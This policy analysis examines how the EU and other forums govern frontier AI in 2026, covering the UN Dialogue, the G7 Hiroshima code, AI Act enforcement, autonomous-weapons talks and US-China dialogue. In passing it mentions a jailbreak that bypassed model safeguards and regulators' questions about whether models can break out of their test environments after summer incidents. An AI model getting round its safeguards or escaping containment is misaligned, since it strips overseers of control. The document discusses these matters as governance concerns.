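The US government opposed the panel from the start. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and most European governments voted in favour. The Trump administration sent only a senior adviser from the White House science office to the Dialogue in July. The adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. The administration has put more effort into Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined in June.

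Chinese officials support a role for the UN while building an organisation of their own. At a conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China first proposed in 2025. No Western government signed, and few African ones did. Some experts at a Brookings discussion thought the organisation was more for show than for making clear commitments. Still, both leading AI powers are investing more in groups they started than in the Dialogue, the one AI forum that includes every country. The Dialogue's future is uncertain, since the Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

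Costa told the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2026, three days after the launch of the September Call, that the UN should play a central role in setting global standards. He named the Digital Compact and the Dialogue as ways to do it. He also said the AI industry "cannot be regulated by a few major global companies" and wanted its governance to be "accountable, transparent and regulated", according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). Xinhua's *European leader backs int'l courts at UN* (2026) quotes him as wanting AI that "serves humanity, not controls it".

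Neither of the UN's new bodies can set a standard, and Costa did not explain, at least in these reports, who would write the standards or how the UN would get the power to adopt them. The September Call was more specific, because it asked governments to explore a new institution. Costa did announce a partnership with Australia, Barbados, Brazil, Canada, India and Kenya to support the UN and international law. It covers far more than AI, but it could help the EU win votes outside Europe, though it will not bring in the United States. At the same General Assembly, Trump was promoting "Super Intelligence" while other leaders asked for safeguards, according to the headline of Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026).

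### The Hiroshima code and what companies report

The EU's position is much stronger in the G7. The European Community began attending in 1977, and the EU now takes part in all the work, although it never holds the rotating presidency. The presidents of the European Commission and the European Council and the leaders of France, Germany and Italy make up five of the nine leaders at G7 summits. But any one of the G7's governments can hold up a text.

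In May 2023 the Japanese presidency started the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's main work on advanced AI. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the leaders agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary eleven-point code of conduct for developers. Under the code, developers should, among other things, test their models and reduce the risks before and after release, publish what the models can and cannot do, share information on incidents, and protect the models against theft. Von der Leyen urged companies to sign up straight away. The Commission saw the code as a stopgap while the AI Act was still being negotiated.

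A code is of little use if nobody can tell who follows it. The G7 has no staff to find out, so in 2024, under the Italian presidency, its governments worked with the OECD on a reporting system. The Commission takes part in the OECD's work under a protocol from 1960. The OECD tried out a questionnaire that summer and launched the final version in February 2025. It has seven parts:

1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
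2. how it manages those risks and keeps its systems secure
3. what it publishes about its advanced models
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents
5. how it helps people recognise AI-generated content
6. what research on safety it does or pays for
7. what it does for wider human interests, such as health or education

Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in spring 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several Japanese companies and some organisations far from the frontier of AI development. Anyone can read the answers on the OECD's website.

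The OECD does not audit the answers, and a company that reports nothing, or leaves out what is embarrassing, faces no penalty. But gaps are easier to spot than in the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, because everyone who reports to the OECD answers the same questions, whereas each company designed its own framework.

Governments updated the questionnaire in May 2026, at the time of the G7 technology ministers' meeting. According to Brookings, the new version draws on additional data sources, and there are efforts to get companies to use the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents. But the leaders' texts a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process, which officials are continuing without much political support.

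The OECD has also influenced European law. The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the one OECD governments had agreed on. As a result, European companies and their partners in Japan or Canada at least start from the same idea of what the rules cover.

### The G7 in Évian

France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and Macron hosted the leaders in Évian from 15 to 17 June. He invited the heads of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, to a working lunch with the leaders. According to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026), OpenAI's Altman asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and give impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. In a closed session, Anthropic's Amodei and Google DeepMind's Hassabis reportedly called instead for a coalition led by the US. Amodei's version would have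 restricted trade in chips to exclude China.

The leaders took up neither idea. They adopted nine declarations, and the most concrete commitments on AI were about children: safety by design, age-appropriate chatbots, and action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The leaders also discussed sharing information on incidents, but Capacity found no framework on frontier AI infrastructure or who controls access to it.

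Access became an urgent question five days before Amodei's appeal, when the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its latest models offline to comply with export controls. Macron thought it was good that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but called the measure "strictly nationalist". His reaction shows why Europeans might hesitate over a US-led coalition, which could give them common testing standards but would also make them more dependent on a government that can withdraw the models at short notice.

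The G7 leaders met a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A summit in the autumn might have gone further on safety, though the US government's opposition to pacing would still have limited it.

### Why the AI Act leaves out the military

The AI Act's exemption for national security also covers systems that companies or governments provide or use exclusively for military or defence purposes. EU lawmakers reasoned that member states are responsible for their own security, that defence policy has its own procedures under the EU treaties, and that international law is the better place for rules on lethal force. The exemption depends on how people use a system, not on who makes it, so if a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, the Act still covers the civilian use.

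A 2021 EU law bars the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, from financing lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control. The ban covers only EU funding, so a member state can still develop such a weapon with its own money.

An EU diplomatic position on weapons requires unanimity, so governments that want to move quickly tend to act alone. The Dutch government started a series of conferences on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023, and Spain hosted the third in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries that attended endorsed its declaration, and the US and China did not. EU leaders can still raise the subject, as Costa did in September 2025 when he told the UN Security Council that AI brought risks of "miscalculation, escalation, and proliferation", according to heise online's *UN Security Council*.

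### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select a target and attack it without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus. All EU member states are parties, but the EU itself can speak only as an observer.

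Member states broadly agree that people should stay in control of autonomous weapons, but differ on how soon they want a treaty and how much they would give up for one. The strongest demands come from Austria, Belgium and Ireland, which pushed with four countries outside Europe for a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a news site's summary of a Guardian report. In 2022, France, Germany, Spain, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands, together with Norway, backed a more cautious plan to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate the rest. Hungary joined the supporters of negotiations late, becoming one of 46 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the existing draft in November 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*.

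The war in Ukraine pulls some of the others in the opposite direction. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because of the threat from Russia. This suggests that they would be reluctant to accept a ban on autonomous weapons that Russia ignored, though it does not show that they oppose rules on these weapons.

The Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch chaired the CCW's group of experts. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), the group's task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". In March 2026 ThePrint reported that the chair expected governments to miss the UN secretary-general's deadline of that year for a binding agreement. On 5 September the Dutch foreign minister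 announced that the 128 states had agreed on a text, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had urged them to use a conference in November to open negotiations on a new protocol, which would be a binding addition to the CCW.

The conference ended early on 21 November after an all-night session. Governments agreed to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether these will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A diplomat from a country that favoured new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

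Accounts of the same night differ. Bot Mutiny describes a collapse, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) is more hopeful. The new mandate is some progress, because governments have agreed to write the instrument itself, whereas previously the experts could write only elements of one. But the consensus rule has not changed, so in 2028 Russia or the US could still reduce the instrument to a political declaration or block it.

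Austria and its partners could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, without the countries that object. Other governments did this to create binding treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The argument for this approach is that a clear ban can change what armies consider acceptable, even in countries that never join. The argument against it is that the main producers would stay out, and that countries bordering a hostile power can quickly change their minds, as the withdrawals from the landmine treaty show. A treaty without Russia would probably also split the EU.

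### Are these forums better than the summits?

| Forum | Are the US and China both in it? | Speed so far | Expertise | Can the results bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Usually | Texts take weeks or months, with up to 16 months between summits | Labs and safety institutes attend | No |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Yes, though the US voted against the panel | 22 months from the promise to the first Dialogue | 40 scientists, who do not test models | No, though the General Assembly could start talks on a treaty |
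| G7 | Only the US | Five months for the Hiroshima code | Officials, with company heads as guests | No |
| OECD | Only the US | 18 months from the code to the first company reports | Permanent staff who collect and classify data | Not its work on AI so far |
| CCW | Yes | Twelve years before drafting an instrument | Diplomats, lawyers and military experts | Yes, for states that join a new protocol |

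The G7 agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct quickly because a few friendly governments wanted roughly the same voluntary code. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can produce law, but only with the consent of the states that have the most to lose from it. Moving talks on frontier AI from the summits to a UN treaty conference would therefore leave the problem of getting American and Chinese consent unsolved, and would probably slow the talks.

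The more promising approach for the EU is to use each forum for what it does well. For example, some governments want a common form for incident reports. The OECD is well suited to write one because it already has a way of classifying incidents and the staff to maintain it. The Chinese government would not be involved in writing the form, so somebody would have to present it to Chinese officials elsewhere, which could happen at the second Dialogue or the Swiss summit.

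## How much leverage do the AI Act and the European market give?

The EU can set the terms on which companies sell AI models to its 450 million people without other governments' consent, which it would need to add a sentence to an international text. A foreign developer can follow the EU's rules everywhere, make a separate version for Europe, or stay out of the European market.

Technology companies have responded to European rules by applying them worldwide, adapting products for Europe, or withholding products from it. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to its customers worldwide. When the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI added privacy controls, some of them only for Europeans, and was back in Italy within a month. In 2024 Meta kept its first Llama models that could read images out of the EU, blaming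 unpredictable regulation.

The spread of EU rules beyond Europe is known as the Brussels effect, a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012. It covers both companies that apply EU rules elsewhere and governments that pass similar laws. Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* explains that the GDPR had both effects. For AI, each effect needs separate evidence, because either can happen without the other.

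### When a European rule should spread

Bradford gave five conditions under which companies should adopt EU rules globally. Frontier models meet some of them better than others.

| Condition | Does it hold for frontier models? |
|---|---|
| The market is too valuable to give up | Mostly, though a developer short of computing power could sell the same capacity elsewhere |
| The regulator can enforce its rules | Partly, because the powers are broad but the staff is small |
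| The rules are stricter than those elsewhere | Yes in most respects, though the leading labs already did some of what the rules require |
| Companies cannot escape by moving | Yes for models sold in Europe, but doubtful for models that a lab only uses internally |
| One standard is cheaper than several | Yes for testing and security, but not for release dates, filters or labels |

The last condition probably matters most. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon gives the same result for users in Lyon and in Chicago. The same goes for protecting a model against theft, since a thief who copies it can use it anywhere. But a company can easily block a feature in one country or release it there later, and OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse customers in China. The Act's safety duties should therefore spread more readily than rules such as those on labelling AI-generated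 images.

The fourth condition is the weak point. The Act applies regardless of where a company has its headquarters, so OpenAI could not avoid it by moving an office. But a lab could train a dangerous model in California and use it there for its own research for months without having any European customers.

### What the largest developers have to do

The Act's strictest duties, on testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security, apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations or learning that it will reach it. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the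 most advanced models.

Open-source developers are not exempt from these duties, and offering a model for download in the EU counts as putting it on the market. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It requires them to always assess the dangers of cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They must also meet deadlines for reporting incidents. For example, if a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send a first report within five days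 of finding out.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Euronews reported that Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI. According to TechInformed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the EU of "overreach" in the rest. No Chinese companies are on the list. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, but must prove in some other way that they meet them.

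The signatures are weaker evidence of enthusiasm for the code than they look. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Still, xAI's choice suggests that it objected more to another part of the code than to safety.

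### What the Commission can do to a company

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office still prefers to start with technical talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice".

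The change matters because European officials previously relied largely on companies' goodwill. Anthropic, for instance, voluntarily offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that from August companies would have to answer information requests and, where necessary, provide access, Agence Europe reported.

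Officials soon began to use the new powers. In an interview reported in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) on 9 September, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had sent requests to some leading developers, without naming them. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents after the summer's incidents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Virkkunen said the requests also covered external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

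If formal investigations follow, the companies could face a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover (a company's total sales) in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Suppose a developer had a turnover of €20 billion:

€20 billion × 0.03 = €600 million

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The choice of year also makes a big difference because the industry is growing so fast. If the same developer had a turnover of only €5 billion the year before, a fine based on that year could not exceed €150 million.

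An actual fine might be much smaller than the maximum. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, hear its side, and consider how serious the breach was and what the company promised under the code. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Even the maximum is modest by EU standards, since the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, allows fines of up to 10% of turnover.

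### Does the Act cover what happens in a lab?

The two likely investigations would test how far the Act applies to a company's research. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, but people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, according to Stanciuc.

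The Commission has three arguments for this. First, the duty to assess systemic risks explicitly includes risks from a model's development, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* shows. Second, the Commission interprets the duties as starting when a model reaches the computing threshold, which happens during training. Third, under the Commission's guidelines, purely internal use can count as putting a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

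The companies can reply that the Commission wrote those guidelines itself and that only the Court can give a binding interpretation. The wording of the research exemption seems to favour them if nobody outside the lab could use the model yet. The exemption should help them little with a model already on sale in Europe, even if the accident happened in a test. So the cases may depend on which models were involved and when each went on sale.

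If the EU lost on this point, it would lose more than a fine, because AI companies increasingly use their best models internally before releasing them. If the Act covers only models released to customers, the Commission may have to wait to act until after the period when a model is most dangerous.

### A small regulator

The AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030, more than the whole office has now, for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

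These numbers look less hopeless given how few companies matter. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI suggested concentrating on the handful of providers with the most capable models, and 72 people can follow that many companies quite closely. The Commission also has a panel of 60 independent experts, which it says held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. But a company with thousands of engineers can produce documents much faster than 72 people can check them.

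### Have companies and governments followed?

The best evidence that the Act has changed companies' behaviour is that several labs published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. California also had a deadline, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the EU. A developer normally has one framework for the whole world, so an improvement made to satisfy the EU should also protect people elsewhere.

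There is less evidence that the Act has affected Chinese developers. The Commission could fine a Chinese company that offers a model in the EU, or demand that it withdraw the model. But many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the Commission cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Governments have been slower to copy the AI Act than they were to copy the GDPR. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest. It imposes duties for "high-impact" uses and for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or less than €20,000. Japan passed an AI law without penalties in 2025. California's SB 53 resembles the European code but may not derive from it.

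Mok suggests that countries are less willing to follow Europe on AI than on privacy because they want their own models, trained on their own languages and data. A government that hopes to create a national AI company has a reason to avoid rules that might burden that company, and Mok notes that some people in France and Germany complain about the Act for the same reason. Privacy law raised this concern less, since few governments expected to produce a rival to Google.

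### The EU delays its own law

In July 2026 the EU adopted its first major changes to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Companies that build AI into products such as medical devices got an extra year.

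Lawmakers gave practical reasons in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), including late technical standards, unprepared national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected. They also softened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, but they banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

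The EU kept the duties for frontier models, and the Commission got its enforcement powers on schedule, so the delay is poor evidence that the EU has given up on frontier safety. But the delay weakens the Act as a model for other countries. A ministry in Brazil or Kenya that was thinking of copying the high-risk rules now has good reason to wait and see whether Europe can make them work.

### American trade threats

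The US government has repeatedly threatened to retaliate against European digital rules. In August 2025, Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs on countries with such rules or digital taxes and to limit exports of American chips to them, according to DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*. That December, the US Trade Representative warned of fees or restrictions on European services and named several companies, including Mistral, that had benefited from access to the American market (listed in Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*).

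The dispute escalated again in July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Trump wrote that the US was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe and promised an immediate investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, DW reported. Section 301 lets a president impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose trade practices the US government finds unfair. The administration had announced new tariffs on about 60 trading partners, including the EU, a day earlier. The investigation would take months, and EU officials hoped to settle the matter through talks, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*.

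Some Americans want a more methodical approach. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, sets out what a Section 301 investigation could contain if talks on the Digital Markets Act failed. Its main complaint is that the EU designs its digital rules to hit American companies. The AI Act is open to a similar complaint because the developers it regulates most strictly are mostly American, although its threshold applies equally to Mistral or a Chinese lab.

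These threats concerned competition law and taxes, not AI safety, and they did not stop the Commission from fining Google or from questioning OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. But an AI Act fine on an American lab could easily become the next dispute, and Washington could retaliate in another field. A tariff on German cars, for example, would hurt people who have nothing to do with AI, and their governments would complain to the Commission.

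The EU has already made promises under this kind of pressure. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara, 2026) describes European commitments to buy large volumes of American AI chips and invest hundreds of billions of euros in the US, made to avoid higher tariffs and export controls.

### Nineteen days without the best models

In June 2026 Europeans found out how little control they have over access to frontier models. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and even to Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

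The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?* The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that every model Anthropic later tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, which suggests that the danger was not specific to these models.

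European governments could do very little about it. The Next Web (2026) reported that the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". According to The Decoder, the Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The French AI and Digital Council warned in *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, that such cut-offs were becoming normal.

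Europe has few substitutes for American AI models. The Next Web calls Mistral the EU's only serious contender at the frontier, and Europe has a small share of the world's AI computing power. The German Marshall Fund notes that Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, but that relying on them would replace one dependence with another. The EU is now preparing measures to reduce its dependence on American technology. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* compares these measures to earlier efforts to keep out Chinese suppliers.

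The episode also shows a problem with the Commission's strongest power, which is to order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU. European businesses would lose access much as they did in June, while their American competitors could go on using the model. The Commission would therefore probably order a withdrawal only if the danger was obvious. Companies know this, which makes the threat less useful in ordinary disputes about testing or paperwork.

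Europe has one asset that the AI industry cannot easily replace, the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. But the Dutch government licenses their export, and ASML depends on American parts and customers. Calcara argues that a more unified European policy on export controls would help the EU use such assets. Member states would first have to agree on how to treat China, which they have not done.

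### Two views of Europe's leverage

People who think the EU has strong leverage can point out that no other democracy has such a complete set of powers over frontier AI. The US federal review of new models is nominally voluntary, and California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine the developer in the example above up to €600 million. Most of the leading Western labs have signed the European code. Europe also does not need to build models to regulate them, just as a country without an aircraft industry can still refuse to let unsafe planes land. Safety testing is expensive and hard to split by region, so the testing a lab has to do for Europe also benefits users elsewhere.

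The opposing view is that the EU regulates products it needs but does not make. A country that rejects an unsafe plane can use a different one, but only a few companies make frontier models, and most are subject to orders from the US government, which can respond to a fine with tariffs or limits on chips. Chinese developers have largely ignored the EU's code of practice, and a lab can do its riskiest work where the Act may not apply. On this view, companies comply because the rules ask for little more than they already do, and they would stop if the rules demanded much more.

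Both views are right about different demands. The Commission can probably get a company to hand over documents, hire an outside evaluator or report an incident, because these cost much less than losing the European market. The Commission is much less likely to make an American lab delay its next model by six months. The AI Act doesn't limit how quickly labs develop models, and the lab could keep using the model internally while it postponed the European release.

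The next year or so should provide better evidence:

| What to watch | Suggests strong leverage | Suggests weak leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | They change how they contain models during tests everywhere | They win on the research exemption, or only send more documents |
| American retaliation over an AI Act case | The Commission continues with the case | It drops the case or settles without any change in practice |
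| New frontier models | They reach Europe on time, with the same safeguards as elsewhere | They arrive late, or with stronger safeguards only in Europe |
| Chinese developers | They give the AI Office the required information | They keep offering models in the EU without doing so, and face no penalty |
| New laws elsewhere | They copy the duties for models or accept the AI Office's test results | They impose lighter duties or none |

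The first evidence will probably come from the investigations, but it could take years because companies can challenge decisions in court. A settlement would be hard to interpret unless the Commission published what the company agreed to change. Late releases are also ambiguous, since a company that delays a model because it lacks computing power may blame the regulator. The clearest sign of leverage would be a lab making a costly change worldwide after the Commission asked for it and before any American law required it.

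## How do the United States and China already deal with each other on AI?

The European Commission can fine an American lab, but it has much less power over a model trained in China and none over how either government uses AI in its armed forces. Much therefore depends on what the United States and China agree. They have discussed AI on and off since 2023, but for most of that time the talks achieved very little. In the autumn of 2026 they agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, though they have not said publicly what counts as one.

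### What each government wants

The Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead and other countries to build on American technology. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 had produced burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and instructed officials to counter Chinese influence in them. On 19 November 2026, Trump told the leaders of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

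This rules out global regulation but leaves room for narrow arrangements between two governments. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

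The Chinese government set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It wants every country to have an equal right to develop AI, and it wants AI to stay under human control. It opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers, by which it mostly means American alliances and export controls. It also supports talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, which is close to what Stubb and Støre asked governments to explore three years later. The initiative contains no binding limits on frontier models.

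Chinese officials have kept to this while dealing with Washington directly. On 28 September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, stressed the UN's central role and said that China was willing to keep talking to the US through the new dialogue, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reproduces a foreign journalist's question to Guo. The journalist said that China had long argued for a broad approach with ethical guidelines and many countries involved, while the Americans wanted only security talks and warnings between particular parties. The journalist added that the new arrangement looked more like the American idea, and asked whether China was changing its position. Guo restated the position and did not say how the new arrangement fitted with it.

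### Where they agree and where they clash

Both governments say that people should stay in control of AI, and neither wants an accident that the other mistakes for an attack. Both also have reason to keep terrorists and criminals from using models to build weapons. In *AI Safety*, a set of short comments from the think tank CEPA (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), Emily Otto sees the problem of control as common ground, since neither government would want an AI that improved itself in the wrong direction.

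In the same collection, Kevin Allison points out that the two sides define risk differently, and that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. This is easy to miss because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A Chinese official who mentions AI *anquan* may mean a model that escapes its developer's control, or a chatbot that criticises the Party. American negotiators can agree with the first concern but would hardly want to help with the second.

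Chips are the most persistent dispute. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, and that few orders were coming in because China was building up its own suppliers. The Americans see the controls as protecting their lead, while the Chinese government sees them as the kind of barrier it opposed in its 2023 initiative.

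The United States and China are in dispute over open-weight models, although the American Action Plan also encourages such models, provided they are American. Chinese labs have released many of the best ones, which Chinese officials present as a benefit to poorer countries. Bessent accuses Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model, which he regards as theft of intellectual property. He also says that "dangerous" Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks. Limiting the release of open-weight models might make sense for safety, but it would hurt Chinese labs more than OpenAI or Anthropic, so Beijing would probably suspect the motive.

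The two governments have sometimes cooperated on AI at the UN. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in the General Assembly, and a few months later the US co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to use AI. Neither resolution was binding. The American position hardened under Trump, whose administration voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI while China backed it.

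### The record of direct contact

| Meeting | What they agreed | What they only discussed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 (Biden and Xi) | To hold government talks on AI | The risks of advanced AI | One round of talks six months later |
| Geneva, May 2024 (officials) | Nothing | AI risks, Chinese misuse of AI, American restrictions | No second round before Biden left office |
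| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Wider risks of military AI | No published plan to verify it |
| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Safeguards, which Xi urged and Trump resisted | AI came up again in Shenzhen |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | By American accounts, human involvement in military decisions and "minimum guardrails" | Superintelligence in general | A further meeting due in Miami in mid-December |

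Before the Woodside meeting, press reports predicted a joint pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, but the two countries did not make one until a year later. At the talks in Geneva, the Americans sent technology and security specialists from the White House and the State Department, while a diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

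The Lima statement is short but is the clearest promise the United States and China have made about AI. France, Britain and the United States had already committed to human control over nuclear weapons in 2022, and American officials had urged China and Russia to do the same. The American and Chinese governments both included the Lima promise in their accounts of the meeting. Neither can check whether the other keeps it, but both have an interest in keeping it because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war.

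The 2026 talks began in a different part of government. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue in September as part of the eighth round of their trade consultations, which Bessent leads for the US. This gives AI a place in a forum that meets often, but the forum also covers tariffs, farm purchases and rare earths, and a dispute over any of them could interrupt the AI talks.

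Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they still agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel, and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Analysts saw no major breakthrough. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, thought the working-level contacts might make the relationship more durable, because such contacts depend less on how the two leaders get on.

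The American and Chinese official texts even use different names for the dialogue. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese version uses "AI" in both places. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use Trump's term. The difference is harmless as long as both terms mean the same thing. But if someone later read "super intelligence" literally, as AI far beyond human ability, the channel might not cover the ordinary agents that caused trouble in the summer of 2026.

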